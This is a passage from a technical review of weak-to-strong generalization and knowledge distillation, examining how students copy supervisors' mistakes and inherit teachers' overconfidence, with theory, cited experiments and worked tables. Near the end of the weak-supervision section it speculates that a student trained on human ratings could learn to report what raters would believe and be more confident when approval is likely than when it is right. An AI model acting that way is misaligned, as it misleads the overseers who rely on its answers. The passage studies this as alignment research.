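The ECE could also have fallen without any change in the students' confidence. If they were underconfident at first, a drop in accuracy would bring accuracy closer to confidence and lower the ECE. If they were overconfident, the same drop by itself would have raised the ECE, so their confidence must have fallen by more than their accuracy. Mean confidence would show which of these happened. Comparing the students with ceiling models trained for as many passes would also help.

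Yao and colleagues prove a similar limit for a model's error, measured as its average KL divergence from the true probabilities. The student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times √d. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly (d = 0) therefore can't improve on it, which fits what happened to GPT-2-XL. But the limit is too loose to be of much numerical use. If the smallest probability any model gives is 0.01, the constant is about 650, and the limit rules nothing out unless d is below 0.00005.

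### Which errors a student filters out

A limit based on average distance treats all the supervisor's errors alike. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) started a line of theory that separates the errors a student copies from the ones it drops.

In the simplest case, fine-tuning leaves the student's representation (the features that the pretrained model calculates from each input) fixed and only chooses a weight for each feature. The student can therefore express any weighted sum of these features, but no other function. When trained with squared loss, it learns the weighted sum closest to the supervisor's labels.

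Split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can express and a part at right angles to everything it can express. The student learns the first part along with the truth and drops the second. If it can also express the truth exactly, Pythagoras' theorem gives

supervisor's squared error = student's squared error + misfit

where misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. The student's gain is then exactly the size of its disagreement with its supervisor. If the student can't express the truth, it also has the error A that it would make even with perfect labels, and the gain is the dropped error minus A.

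The expressible errors roughly correspond to the predictable errors of the previous section, and the dropped ones to random errors. But here, which errors are expressible depends on the student's features, so the same supervisor can be good for one student and bad for another.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The result depends on whether the student can express the largest part of the supervisors' error.

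A second example from the same paper shows why the better supervisor can be impossible to identify. Every input has three features, u, z and v, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. The student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 predicts 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 predicts −2u + z − v. Dropping v leaves their students with 2u + z and −2u + z. The truth is u/2 + v in world A and −u/2 − v in world B. The squared errors follow from these formulas:

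| World | Supervisor 1 | Student of supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Student of supervisor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| B | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

In world A, supervisor 1 produces the better student, even though that student is worse than its supervisor. Supervisor 2's student is 3 points better than its supervisor but still worse than supervisor 1's student. The best training labels are a mixture with a weight of 5/8 on supervisor 1 and 3/8 on supervisor 2, which reduces the student's error to 2. In world B, the best weights are reversed.

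Without true labels, a developer can't tell world A from world B, because the inputs, both supervisors' predictions and both students are identical in the two. Any rule for deciding whether a student trained on supervisor 1 will beat supervisor 1 must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. An equal mixture is the safest choice and gives an error of 2.25 in both. A few true labels could show which world it is.

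Neither more unlabelled data nor agreement between supervisors can reveal an error that all the supervisors share. If the truth shifts by some amount and every supervisor's error shifts by the opposite amount, their predictions stay the same. Disagreement between supervisors shows only how their errors differ.

A supervisor's own accuracy can therefore be a very poor guide to how useful its labels are. An inaccurate supervisor can still be a good source of labels if the student would drop its large errors and keep only its small ones. Li and Cai prove that weighting supervisors by their own errors can leave the student with an arbitrarily large multiple of the avoidable error. Their results cover linear learners on a fixed representation. Most language-model experiments use full fine-tuning, which also changes the features and therefore which errors the student can express.

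### Cross-entropy and the average supervisor

Most classifiers learn with cross-entropy and not squared loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and KL divergence. Each one starts from a convex function φ, and the divergence between x and y is the height of φ at x above its tangent at y:

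D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ∇φ(y)·(x − y)

If φ is the squared length of x, D is the squared distance. If φ is the sum of x_i log x_i over a set of probabilities, D is the KL divergence.

The extension requires the student's possible predictions to form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two functions it could learn is also learnable. Classifiers that turn scores into probabilities in the usual way don't meet this requirement. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid the problem by making the student a weighted average of k models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

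Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the convexity requirement by averaging over training runs. They prove that

student's expected error ≤ supervisor's expected error − expected misfit + ε

The remainder ε depends on how far the student's predictions are from an average of supervisors' predictions. If the whole experiment were repeated many times with new training data, the runs that ended with the same student would have different supervisors. Xu and colleagues call the average of those supervisors' predictions the posterior mean teacher. If the student matches that average, ε is zero and the gain equals the misfit. For KL divergence, the average is over log-probabilities.

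Their worked example is a regression in which a supervisor's weights vary between runs with variance B. The student has a very large number of random features and n labelled examples with d_w input dimensions, with the ratio γ = n/d_w fixed below 1. As the student grows, ε goes to zero and the misfit approaches B(1 − γ). With half as many examples as dimensions, the student's expected squared error is B/2 lower than the supervisor's. The student improves because it has too few examples to copy all of one supervisor's weights.

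Averaging supervisors' predictions removes only the errors that vary from run to run. If every supervisor misreads double negatives, their average will too. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of one small model on separate parts of the data and averaged their predictions. On Amazon reviews, GPT-2 and Qwen students trained on the averaged predictions had lower test loss than students trained on a single supervisor's, mainly because the variance fell. But most of the loss was bias, the error that remains after averaging over runs, and larger students reduced that more.

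### What lower error means for calibration

A student can have a lower error than its supervisor and worse calibration. An example is the student from the previous section that gives the correct answer 0.68 every time, after learning from a calibrated supervisor with 80% accuracy and random errors. The table compares the two:

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
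| Supervisor | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.160 |
| Student | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.102 |

The Brier score is a squared error, so the filtering theory applies, and the misfit is 0.058, exactly the student's gain over its supervisor. The student dropped the part of the supervisor's error that it could not predict. It kept the average effect of the supervisor's mistakes and hedging, which pulls every probability towards 0.5. As a result, the student's error is more than a third lower than the supervisor's, but it is poorly calibrated, whereas the supervisor was perfectly calibrated.

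This is possible because the Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is the mean squared difference between each confidence level and the accuracy of the answers given at that level. The second is the uncertainty that remains among answers at the same level, which is lower for a model with good discrimination. Misfit theory applies to the sum, and in this example the second part improves by more than the first worsens.

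A guarantee on error still limits miscalibration. Neither part of the Brier score can be negative, so the ECE cannot exceed the score's square root. In the table, that limit is 0.40 for the supervisor and 0.32 for the student, and the student's ECE reaches it. A student with a very low Brier score must therefore be well calibrated, regardless of its supervisor.

For cross-entropy, Xu and colleagues conclude that a more confident student is more likely to outperform its supervisor, but extra confidence does not guarantee a lower loss. In their inequality, the upper limit on the student's loss includes the entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly the student spreads its probability over the answers. A more confident student has lower entropy, but the other terms in the inequality also change with its confidence.

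Whether raising a student's confidence helps depends on its calibration. If the student in the table raised its confidence from 0.68 to 0.99, its cross-entropy would fall from 0.39 to 0.01, and its underconfidence would almost disappear. But if a student has copied predictable errors and is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8, the same increase to 0.99 would raise its cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.93 and give it an overconfidence gap of +0.19. A developer who has only the supervisor's labels can't tell which of these two students they have.

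Xu and colleagues also recommend reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of label and prediction. For a supervisor that gives "true" a probability of w and a student that gives it s, the loss is

−s log w − (1 − s) log(1 − w)

In their experiments, the loss kept accuracy high even when they squeezed the supervisor's probabilities almost to 0.5, while ordinary cross-entropy failed. This is because the loss is linear in s, so its minimum is always at s = 0 or s = 1. The drawback is that a supervisor that gives "true" 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 both push the student towards complete confidence in "true". Ordinary cross-entropy would have its minimum at s = 0.51 and s = 0.99, respectively.

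Xu and colleagues' best-performing methods mix the two losses. One uses reverse cross-entropy only for the labels in which the supervisor is least confident. With Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B on human preferences between chatbot replies, it raised the student's accuracy from 66.0% to 69.2%. They compared the methods by accuracy, which doesn't measure whether the student became overconfident on the labels its supervisor had doubted. Osooli, Batool and colleagues warn of a related risk in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, that a strong student can become confidently wrong in its supervisor's blind spots.

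## Does a stronger student copy its supervisor's confident mistakes?

Stronger students copy some of their supervisors' mistakes, but far from all. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the largest students copied the fewest. That could change with more training data or supervisors whose mistakes are easier to predict. Researchers know much less about how confident students are in the mistakes they copy, because most experiments measure only whether answers are right.

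### How many mistakes students copy

Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. They tested language tasks, chess puzzles and predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. In all three, agreement was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if student and supervisor share some mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of questions, or at least a third of those the supervisor gets wrong.

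A student and its supervisor can make the same mistake without copying, because some questions are hard for both. To help separate the two cases, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used the ceiling model (the same large model trained on true labels). They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the same language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, the students 82.5% and the ceilings 86.3%, a PGR of about 0.46. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling got right, the students were right 71.9% of the time. If each question has two options, as in the original versions of these tasks, the students gave the supervisor's wrong answer to the other 28.1%. Not all of that is copying, because two models trained on true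 labels would also disagree sometimes. The students also learned things from their supervisors that the ceilings had not learned from true labels. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time.

Copying builds up during training. In Burns and colleagues' preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it finished its first pass through the data. The student had not seen any example twice, so it can't have been memorising individual labels and was probably learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes. When the size gap was smaller, accuracy usually kept rising.

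Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires true labels. On the language tasks, developers who stopped when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out questions would have gained only about 5 of the 15 points.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, especially on questions that the supervisors got wrong. Burns and colleagues found the same trend when they replaced agreement with cross-entropy, which depends on the student's probabilities. This is the closest they came to measuring confidence in copied mistakes, but it is ambiguous because cross-entropy against a soft label rises when the student gives the supervisor's answer a low probability and also when it gives that answer a much higher probability than the supervisor did.

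A student that disagrees with its supervisor can still be wrong. On chess puzzles, larger students agreed less with a given supervisor but recovered a smaller share of the performance gap. A chess position offers many bad moves, so a student can avoid its supervisor's mistake and still make a different one. Some students of very weak supervisors did worse on the puzzles after fine-tuning than before.

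### Mistakes that are easy to imitate

A small language model's mistakes may be unusually hard for a larger one to learn. Burns and colleagues tested this by changing the kind of mistake while keeping the error rate the same.

One experiment trained simple linear classifiers on the features that a mid-sized model calculates from science questions. The student could use more of these features than the supervisor, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it was only slightly more accurate. A student trained instead on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's error rate, became much more accurate than its labels.

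Burns and colleagues then combined the two kinds of mistake by randomly flipping some labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's accuracy was about the same as the supervisor's before the flips. It had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones, as the theory of wrong labels predicts. Because the labels in these experiments were hard, the same theory implies that the student would be highly confident in its remaining mistakes, but they reported only accuracy and agreement.

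They also fine-tuned whole language models on labels with artificial mistakes. When the mistakes fell on the longest prompts, the student learned to imitate them quickly. When they were random, its accuracy often improved throughout training. With a real small model's mistakes, the result was in between, and the student's accuracy improved for a while and then declined.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answers trivially easy to copy by ending every prompt with text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", where the opinion was always the supervisor's. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, even though the student had the same abilities as before and the labels were no worse.

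Real data can contain less obvious cues, such as demographic details that happen to correlate with a label. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses regression models in which such correlations can stop the student from improving on its teacher.

### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer. Let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to "true", and s the student's probability. Let h be the student's own answer turned into a hard label, which is 1 if s is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary confidence loss is

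loss = (1 − α) × CE(s, w) + α × CE(s, h)

where CE(s, w) is the cross-entropy of the student's probability s against the label w. They reset t for each batch so that exactly half of the examples were above it, which suits tasks with equal numbers of "true" and "false" answers. The weight α rose from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

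Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so this is the same as training the student on a single mixed label:

(1 − α)w + αh

Suppose the supervisor gives "true" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "true". Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the mixed label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 = 0.825, so the student becomes more confident in its disagreement.

If t is 0.5, no label can by itself push the student across the threshold once α passes 0.5, however sure the supervisor is. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. The student's answers at that point therefore matter a lot, which may be why Xu and colleagues warn that the warm-up phase needs careful tuning.

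With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the new loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the supervisor's labels it had trained on. But the loss made smaller students slightly worse, and it did little when the prompt revealed the supervisor's answer, where the average PGR was 4.6%.

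Later tests, all with smaller gaps between the models, found that the confidence loss helped much less. The research group EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimated that its two models fall in the range of sizes where Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect.

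Xu and colleagues compared the losses on three pairs of GPT-2 models. The confidence loss raised accuracy from 93.88% to 94.51% for one pair and lowered it slightly for the other two. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also reports a slight improvement, with α set to only 0.2. The evidence for the jump to nearly 80% therefore still comes mainly from the original experiments, where the gaps between supervisor and student were very large.

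### Better answers, worse calibration

Burns and colleagues did not report a calibration error for any student, with or without the confidence loss. They comment on calibration once, in an appendix, where they say the supervisors' labels were typically well calibrated. If so, the students had little overconfidence to copy from those labels.

The confidence loss could make students overconfident anyway. When α is 0.75, the mixed label is always at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. A student that fits these labels closely is therefore at least 75% confident in every answer, so it is overconfident on any group of questions where it is right less than 75% of the time.

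Accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse, as in this invented example. A supervisor answers 100 two-option questions, gives each of its answers a probability of 0.7, and gets 70 right. One student copies it exactly. A second student trains with the confidence loss and gets 80 right. The supervisor and the second student are both right on 65 questions and both wrong on 15. Only the second student is right on 15, and only the supervisor is right on 5. The second student's confidence is 0.925 where it agrees with the supervisor and 0.825 where it disagrees.

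| | Exact copy | Trained with the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Mean confidence | 0.70 | 0.905 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.00 | +0.105 |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.105 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.171 |
| Confidence in the 15 shared mistakes | 0.70 | 0.925 |

The confidence loss helps on the 15 questions where it keeps the student from replacing a right answer with a wrong label. It also raises the student's confidence on every other question, including the 15 that both models get wrong. The Brier score improves because the student gets more answers right, which masks its worse calibration.

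None of the published tests of this loss would detect the problem. EleutherAI scored its models by AUROC, which here measures how well their probabilities rank true items above false ones. Inflated confidence can leave that score unchanged.

Osooli and colleagues came closer to measuring whether students copy their supervisors' confident mistakes. They trained students in four ways, including ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, and used continuous confidence scores to look for students that were confidently wrong in their supervisors' blind spots. Variance in the strong model's predictions gave useful early warning of these errors. Statistical dependence between the two models was a weaker warning sign and could not by itself explain the errors, which suggests that not all of the students' confident mistakes are copied from their supervisors.

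A more direct test would compare the student's confidence with the ceiling's on only the questions the supervisor got wrong. If the student were more confident than the ceiling in the supervisor's wrong answers, the supervisor's labels would be the likely cause. The result also matters for choosing which weak labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student's learning entirely when the data shift.

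### Would a more capable student copy more?

The training objective gives a reason to expect stronger students to copy more. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the labels perfectly would give a PGR of zero. A more capable student can fit more complicated patterns, so it should come closer to that limit. EleutherAI makes the same argument in Bayesian terms. Pretraining gives the student a strong prior in favour of the truth, but the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules than for the truth, so enough of them would eventually outweigh the prior.

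The evidence against copying is that larger students copied fewer mistakes. One explanation is pseudolabel correction, from a theory summarised in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025). If a mislabelled question resembles many correctly labelled ones, a student that treats similar questions alike can't learn the mistake without getting the others wrong. But a student that can tell the mislabelled questions from the similar ones can learn the mistakes and still get the others right.

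Both arguments can be right, because a more capable student learns both the truth and its supervisor's mistakes more easily. When fine-tuning is limited, pretraining gives the truth an advantage. The results on training length fit this account. A large student starts out correctly answering many questions that its supervisor gets wrong, so it has more accuracy to lose as it learns the supervisor's patterns. It can lose some of that accuracy and still copy fewer mistakes than a small student.

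Too many weak labels can reduce a student's advantage over its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) trained small networks on synthetic data. With 75 weak labels the student hardly improved on its supervisor, and with 2,000 it did better. With 20,000 it improved early and then got worse as training went on. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also finds that an intermediate number of labels is best. It cites a 2025 study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than its teacher.

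The effect of the student's size also depends on the training method. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to end a list one item too early in about 22% of its answers, then used it to teach three smaller models. This is distillation from a stronger teacher, so it isn't direct evidence about weak supervisors, but it varies the student's size while keeping the teacher and its mistake the same. The table gives the rise in each student's error rate, in percentage points.

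| Student's size (parameters) | Learned from the teacher's complete answers | Learned the teacher's next token at each point in its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| 2 billion | 23.2 | 16.4 |
| 4 billion | 22.6 | 14.8 |

Larger students copied the teacher's confident mistakes less when they wrote the answers themselves, though the uncertainty ranges for the smallest and largest students overlap. When trained on the teacher's own answers, larger students copied no less than smaller ones.

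With another loss, reverse KL divergence, the student copied the mistake almost not at all in the same number of steps. That loss changes each token's score in proportion to the probability the student already gives it. So if the student makes the mistake 0.07% of the time and the teacher 20%, the initial push towards the mistake is about 50 times weaker than with the losses in the table. But this mostly delays copying. When Li and colleagues trained a different Qwen student for five times as long, three of eight runs learned the mistake.

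Accuracy tests can miss this kind of copying. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the teachers' most probable answers were still valid, and the mistake showed up only when answers were sampled at random. On one pair of Qwen models, checking only the student's most probable answer also missed the inherited mistake. A student can copy the probability its teacher assigns to a mistake without changing its own top answer, which alters its calibration but not its measured accuracy.

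*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found a similar split when weaker teachers were used for distillation during pretraining. They generally improved students' accuracy on later tasks. But every smaller teacher made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like its training data, a measure that depends on the probabilities the student assigns. Larger students were more prone to this decline than smaller ones.

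A student can also share its supervisor's mistakes without learning them from it. Goel and colleagues found that students gained less on tasks where they and their supervisors already made similar mistakes before training. The researchers also compared 130 language models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. This trend matters most when the supervisor is nearly as capable as the student, and less when the supervisor is very weak, because a strong student may find its mistakes easy to avoid.

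The finding that larger students copy less seems more likely to apply only to short fine-tuning on a small model's unfamiliar mistakes than to hold in general. Human supervisors are a harder case, because a student pretrained on human writing may already be able to predict its raters' mistakes. Fine-tuning on their labels could then teach it to report what they would believe, and to be more confident when they are likely to approve than when it is likely to be correct.

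## Does a teacher's overconfidence pass through its output probabilities?

A teacher's overconfidence usually passes through its output probabilities, at least in part. A student that learns from these probabilities often ends up about as confident as the teacher, but its overconfidence gap can be larger or smaller because the gap also depends on how many answers the student gets right.

Nearly all the evidence comes from distillation, where the teacher is usually larger and more accurate than the student, the reverse of weak-to-strong training. A small student that copies its teacher's confidence but gets fewer answers right becomes more overconfident than the teacher. A student that is stronger than its teacher may get more answers right, in which case the same confidence exceeds its accuracy by less. But a stronger student can also reproduce the teacher's probabilities more exactly, including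 the inflated ones.

### How soft labels carry confidence

A classifier calculates a score for each possible answer, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of answer i, then

p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ sum over answers j of exp(z_j ÷ T)

T is the temperature, which is 1 in normal use. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities and a lower one concentrates them on the most likely answer, but neither changes which answer ranks first.

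The usual distillation loss compares the two models' probabilities at the same temperature, and often adds cross-entropy (CE) on the true labels:

loss = λ × T² × KL(teacher, student) + (1 − λ) × CE(student, true label)

The weight λ sets how much of the loss comes from the teacher, and T² makes up for the weaker gradients at high temperatures.

Suppose a teacher gives three answers logits of 6, 2 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002, which is almost the hard label 1, 0, 0. Replacing this soft label with the hard one would change the gradient on the student's logit for the top answer by only 0.02, so the student gets almost no sign of the teacher's doubt.

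At T = 4 the same logits give 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140, so the student learns more about how the wrong answers compare, but it doesn't end up less confident. If the loss doesn't include true labels, it reaches zero when the student's logits equal the teacher's (up to a constant). In normal use the student then gives its top answer 0.980, just as the teacher does. To make the student less confident, developers have to soften the teacher's logits but not the student's. They can do this with temperature scaling, choosing a temperature that brings the teacher's confidence closer to its accuracy.

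Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, describe an overconfident teacher's label as a mixture of a calibrated soft label and a hard label. If the hard label's share is k and the teacher's labels have weight λ in the student's loss, the total weight on hard labels is 1 − λ + λk. With λ = 0.9 and k = 0.5, the total is 0.55, so the student learns mostly from hard labels even though the teacher's labels have 90% of the weight. The formula assumes that the teacher's top answer is right. When that answer is wrong, the hard part of the teacher's label trains the student towards the mistake.

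### An overconfident language model and its student

Brown and Russell (2026) give the clearest figures for language models in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*. They used AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems with five options each. The teacher was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the student was a text classifier with 86 million parameters. The student's loss gave soft labels a weight of 0.7 and true labels a weight of 0.3.

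Brown and Russell also trained a probe, a small network that predicts the right answer from the teacher's hidden states (the numbers it calculates internally before producing output). They trained a second student on the probe's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | +29.8 |
| Student of the teacher | 48% | 26.6% | +21.4 |
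| Probe on the teacher's hidden states | 52% | 50.3% | +1.7 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | +6.1 |

The student has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than its teacher, but it is hard to call that an improvement. The student's accuracy is not far above the 20% expected from guessing, and its confidence is 1.8 times its accuracy, compared with 1.7 times for the teacher. The student's confidence probably fell because it couldn't predict which option the teacher would choose, and so learned the average of the teacher's labels.

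Both students had the same architecture and the same share of true labels, so the 15-point difference between their gaps comes from the soft labels. But those labels differed in accuracy as well as confidence. Brown and Russell also trained the probe on the questions it then labelled for the student, so it was probably more confident on those than on the test questions in the table.

The only measurements were mean confidence and accuracy, which can't establish that the probe is calibrated. Suppose it assigned 80% confidence to half of its answers and 24% to the other half, and was right 50.3% of the time in each half. Its mean confidence would still be 52%, only 1.7 points above its accuracy, but its ECE would be 0.28.

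### Changing only the teacher's confidence

Temperature scaling changes a teacher's confidence without changing its answers, so it can show how confidence alone affects the student. Kim, Park and colleagues tried it on image classifiers, using CIFAR-100. They first trained two kinds of student with 17 different teachers. The teacher's calibration error explained 92% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, respectively, while the teacher's accuracy explained 68% and 56%.

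The correlation could have other causes, since the 17 teachers differed in many ways. To test this, the researchers divided a teacher's logits by 1.5 before distillation and changed nothing else. With standard distillation, this raised the student's accuracy for 10 of 11 pairs of models, by up to 2.2 points. For two pairs, they also reported how much of the ECE came from overconfidence and how much from underconfidence. Subtracting the underconfidence part from the overconfidence part gives the overconfidence gap, and adding the accuracy to this gap gives the mean confidence.

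| Teacher and student | Teacher's logits | Teacher's confidence | Teacher's gap | Student's confidence | Student's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | Unchanged | 88.7% | +9.2 | 89.6% | +16.9 |
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | Divided by 1.5 | 78.8% | −0.6 | 81.9% | +8.2 |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | Unchanged | 86.8% | +11.2 | 86.5% | +11.1 |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | Divided by 1.5 | 77.5% | +1.9 | 78.0% | +2.2 |

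In every row, the student's mean confidence is within about 3 points of its teacher's. When the teacher became less confident, so did the student. The gaps between confidence and accuracy match only for the second pair, where student and teacher are about equally accurate. ShuffleNetV1 was 6 to 7 points less accurate than its teacher, so it was still overconfident by 8.2 points when its teacher no longer was.

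In *FIRST*, Shum, Xu and colleagues (2024) found much the same in language models. They distilled Llama models with 13 or 33 billion parameters into students with 7 billion, using the probabilities of the teacher's five most likely tokens. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the largest teacher had an ECE of 0.102 and its student had an ECE of 0.094. When they rescaled the teacher's probabilities before distillation, the student's ECE was 0.029 and its accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.8%. Across three model families and four tests, rescaling lowered the student's ECE in 11 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other.

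A model of the student's size trained on CommonsenseQA's true labels had an ECE of 0.118. Even with an unscaled, overconfident teacher, learning from the teacher's probabilities therefore led to slightly better calibration than learning from hard labels, as it did in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

The extreme case is a teacher that puts all its probability on one answer. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues compared students that learned a language model's full probabilities for the next token with students that learned only its most likely token. The teachers were very well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.004 to 0.006, and the students had 198 million parameters. Students trained on the full probabilities were well calibrated, while those trained on single tokens were overconfident. Increasing the training data from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion improved calibration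 with full probabilities and worsened it with single tokens. When the researchers scored the overconfident students against the teacher's most likely tokens instead of the real text, the students appeared calibrated.

### How regularisation can shrink the gap

Regularisation is anything in training that discourages a model from fitting its training labels too exactly. Soft labels can do this because they stop the student from pushing its top probability to 1. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, added a second form called mixup, which blends two training pictures into one, for example 70% dog and 30% car. The teacher labels the blend, and the student learns to change its probabilities gradually as the mix shifts from one picture to the other.

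Medina and colleagues used four teachers and a student with about 2.6 million parameters. On CIFAR-100 the student saw no true labels, so its confidence could come only from the teacher's labels and how it generalised from them. The table gives overconfidence gaps in percentage points, calculated from the models' accuracies and mean confidences.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's gap | Student's gap without mixup | Student's gap with mixup |
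|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 92.2% | −0.3 | +3.5 | +1.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.5% | +1.2 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| ResNet152V2 | 82.6% | +6.2 | +6.0 | +4.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.0% | −2.9 | −3.1 | −3.6 |

Without mixup, the students of the two less accurate teachers had almost the same gaps between confidence and accuracy as their teachers, one overconfident and the other underconfident. The students of the two most accurate teachers became more overconfident than their teachers because their accuracy fell to about 83% and their confidence fell by less. A well-calibrated teacher therefore doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated student. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) also illustrates how distillation can fail to pass calibration from a large model to a small one.

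Mixup partly corrected the overconfidence that came from ResNet152V2, with an ECE of 0.062 for the teacher and 0.050 for the student. Medina and colleagues attribute this to mixup correcting the teacher's overconfident predictions, but the student's mean confidence was 88.9%, slightly above the teacher's 88.7%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank because regularisation helped the student generalise better, raising its accuracy to 84.1%.

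Kim, Park and colleagues' temperature scaling worked mainly by lowering confidence. A higher shared temperature had a similar but weaker effect in the mixup experiments. Raising the temperature from 2 to 10 reduced the ResNet152V2 student's confidence to 86.9% and its ECE to 0.037. The same change raised the ECE of ConvNeXt-Tiny's underconfident student from 0.036 to 0.067.

Lowering a teacher's confidence can also make its student underconfident. In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) retrained a 12-layer BERT text classifier to be less certain on difficult examples. When its top answer was wrong, they also moved some of that answer's probability to the right one. They then distilled the classifier into students with four or six layers. On Banking77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types, their student's ECE on wrong answers was 0.277, compared with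 0.747 or more for three other distillation methods. But its ECE over all answers was 0.359, compared with 0.076 or less for the others, because it was badly underconfident. Its overall ECE was the worst of the four methods on all five datasets.

The ECE on wrong answers is the mean confidence in those answers, since their accuracy is zero, so any method that makes a student less confident about everything will lower it. The student's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.83 after ordinary distillation, which is better evidence for the method.

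### How far the experiments can be compared

| Experiment | Models | Held fixed | Changed | Calibration measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Russell | Text, 7 billion parameters to 86 million | Student and share of true labels | Accuracy and confidence of the soft labels | Mean confidence against accuracy |
| Kim, Park and colleagues | Small image classifiers | Teacher's answers | Teacher's confidence | ECE, split into over- and underconfidence |
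| Shum and colleagues | Text, 13 or 33 billion to 7 billion | Teacher's answers | Teacher's confidence | ECE |
| Medina and colleagues | Images, student of about 2.6 million | Teacher and student | Mixup | Mean confidence and ECE |
| Kim, Kim and colleagues | Text, 12 layers to 4 or 6 | Size of teacher and student | Teacher's training and its wrong labels | ECE, Brier score and AUROC |

The two experiments that changed only the teacher's confidence are the best evidence that overconfidence passes through soft labels. Their results agree, although one used small image classifiers and the other used language models with billions of parameters. All five experiments used questions with a fixed list of options, where a single probability expresses the model's confidence.

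Longer tasks may be harder because an agent, a model that acts over many steps, can drift into situations its teacher would have avoided. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that confidence estimates fitted to the teacher will be too optimistic for the student in those situations, and notes that hardly anyone has tested this.

### When the teacher is the weaker model

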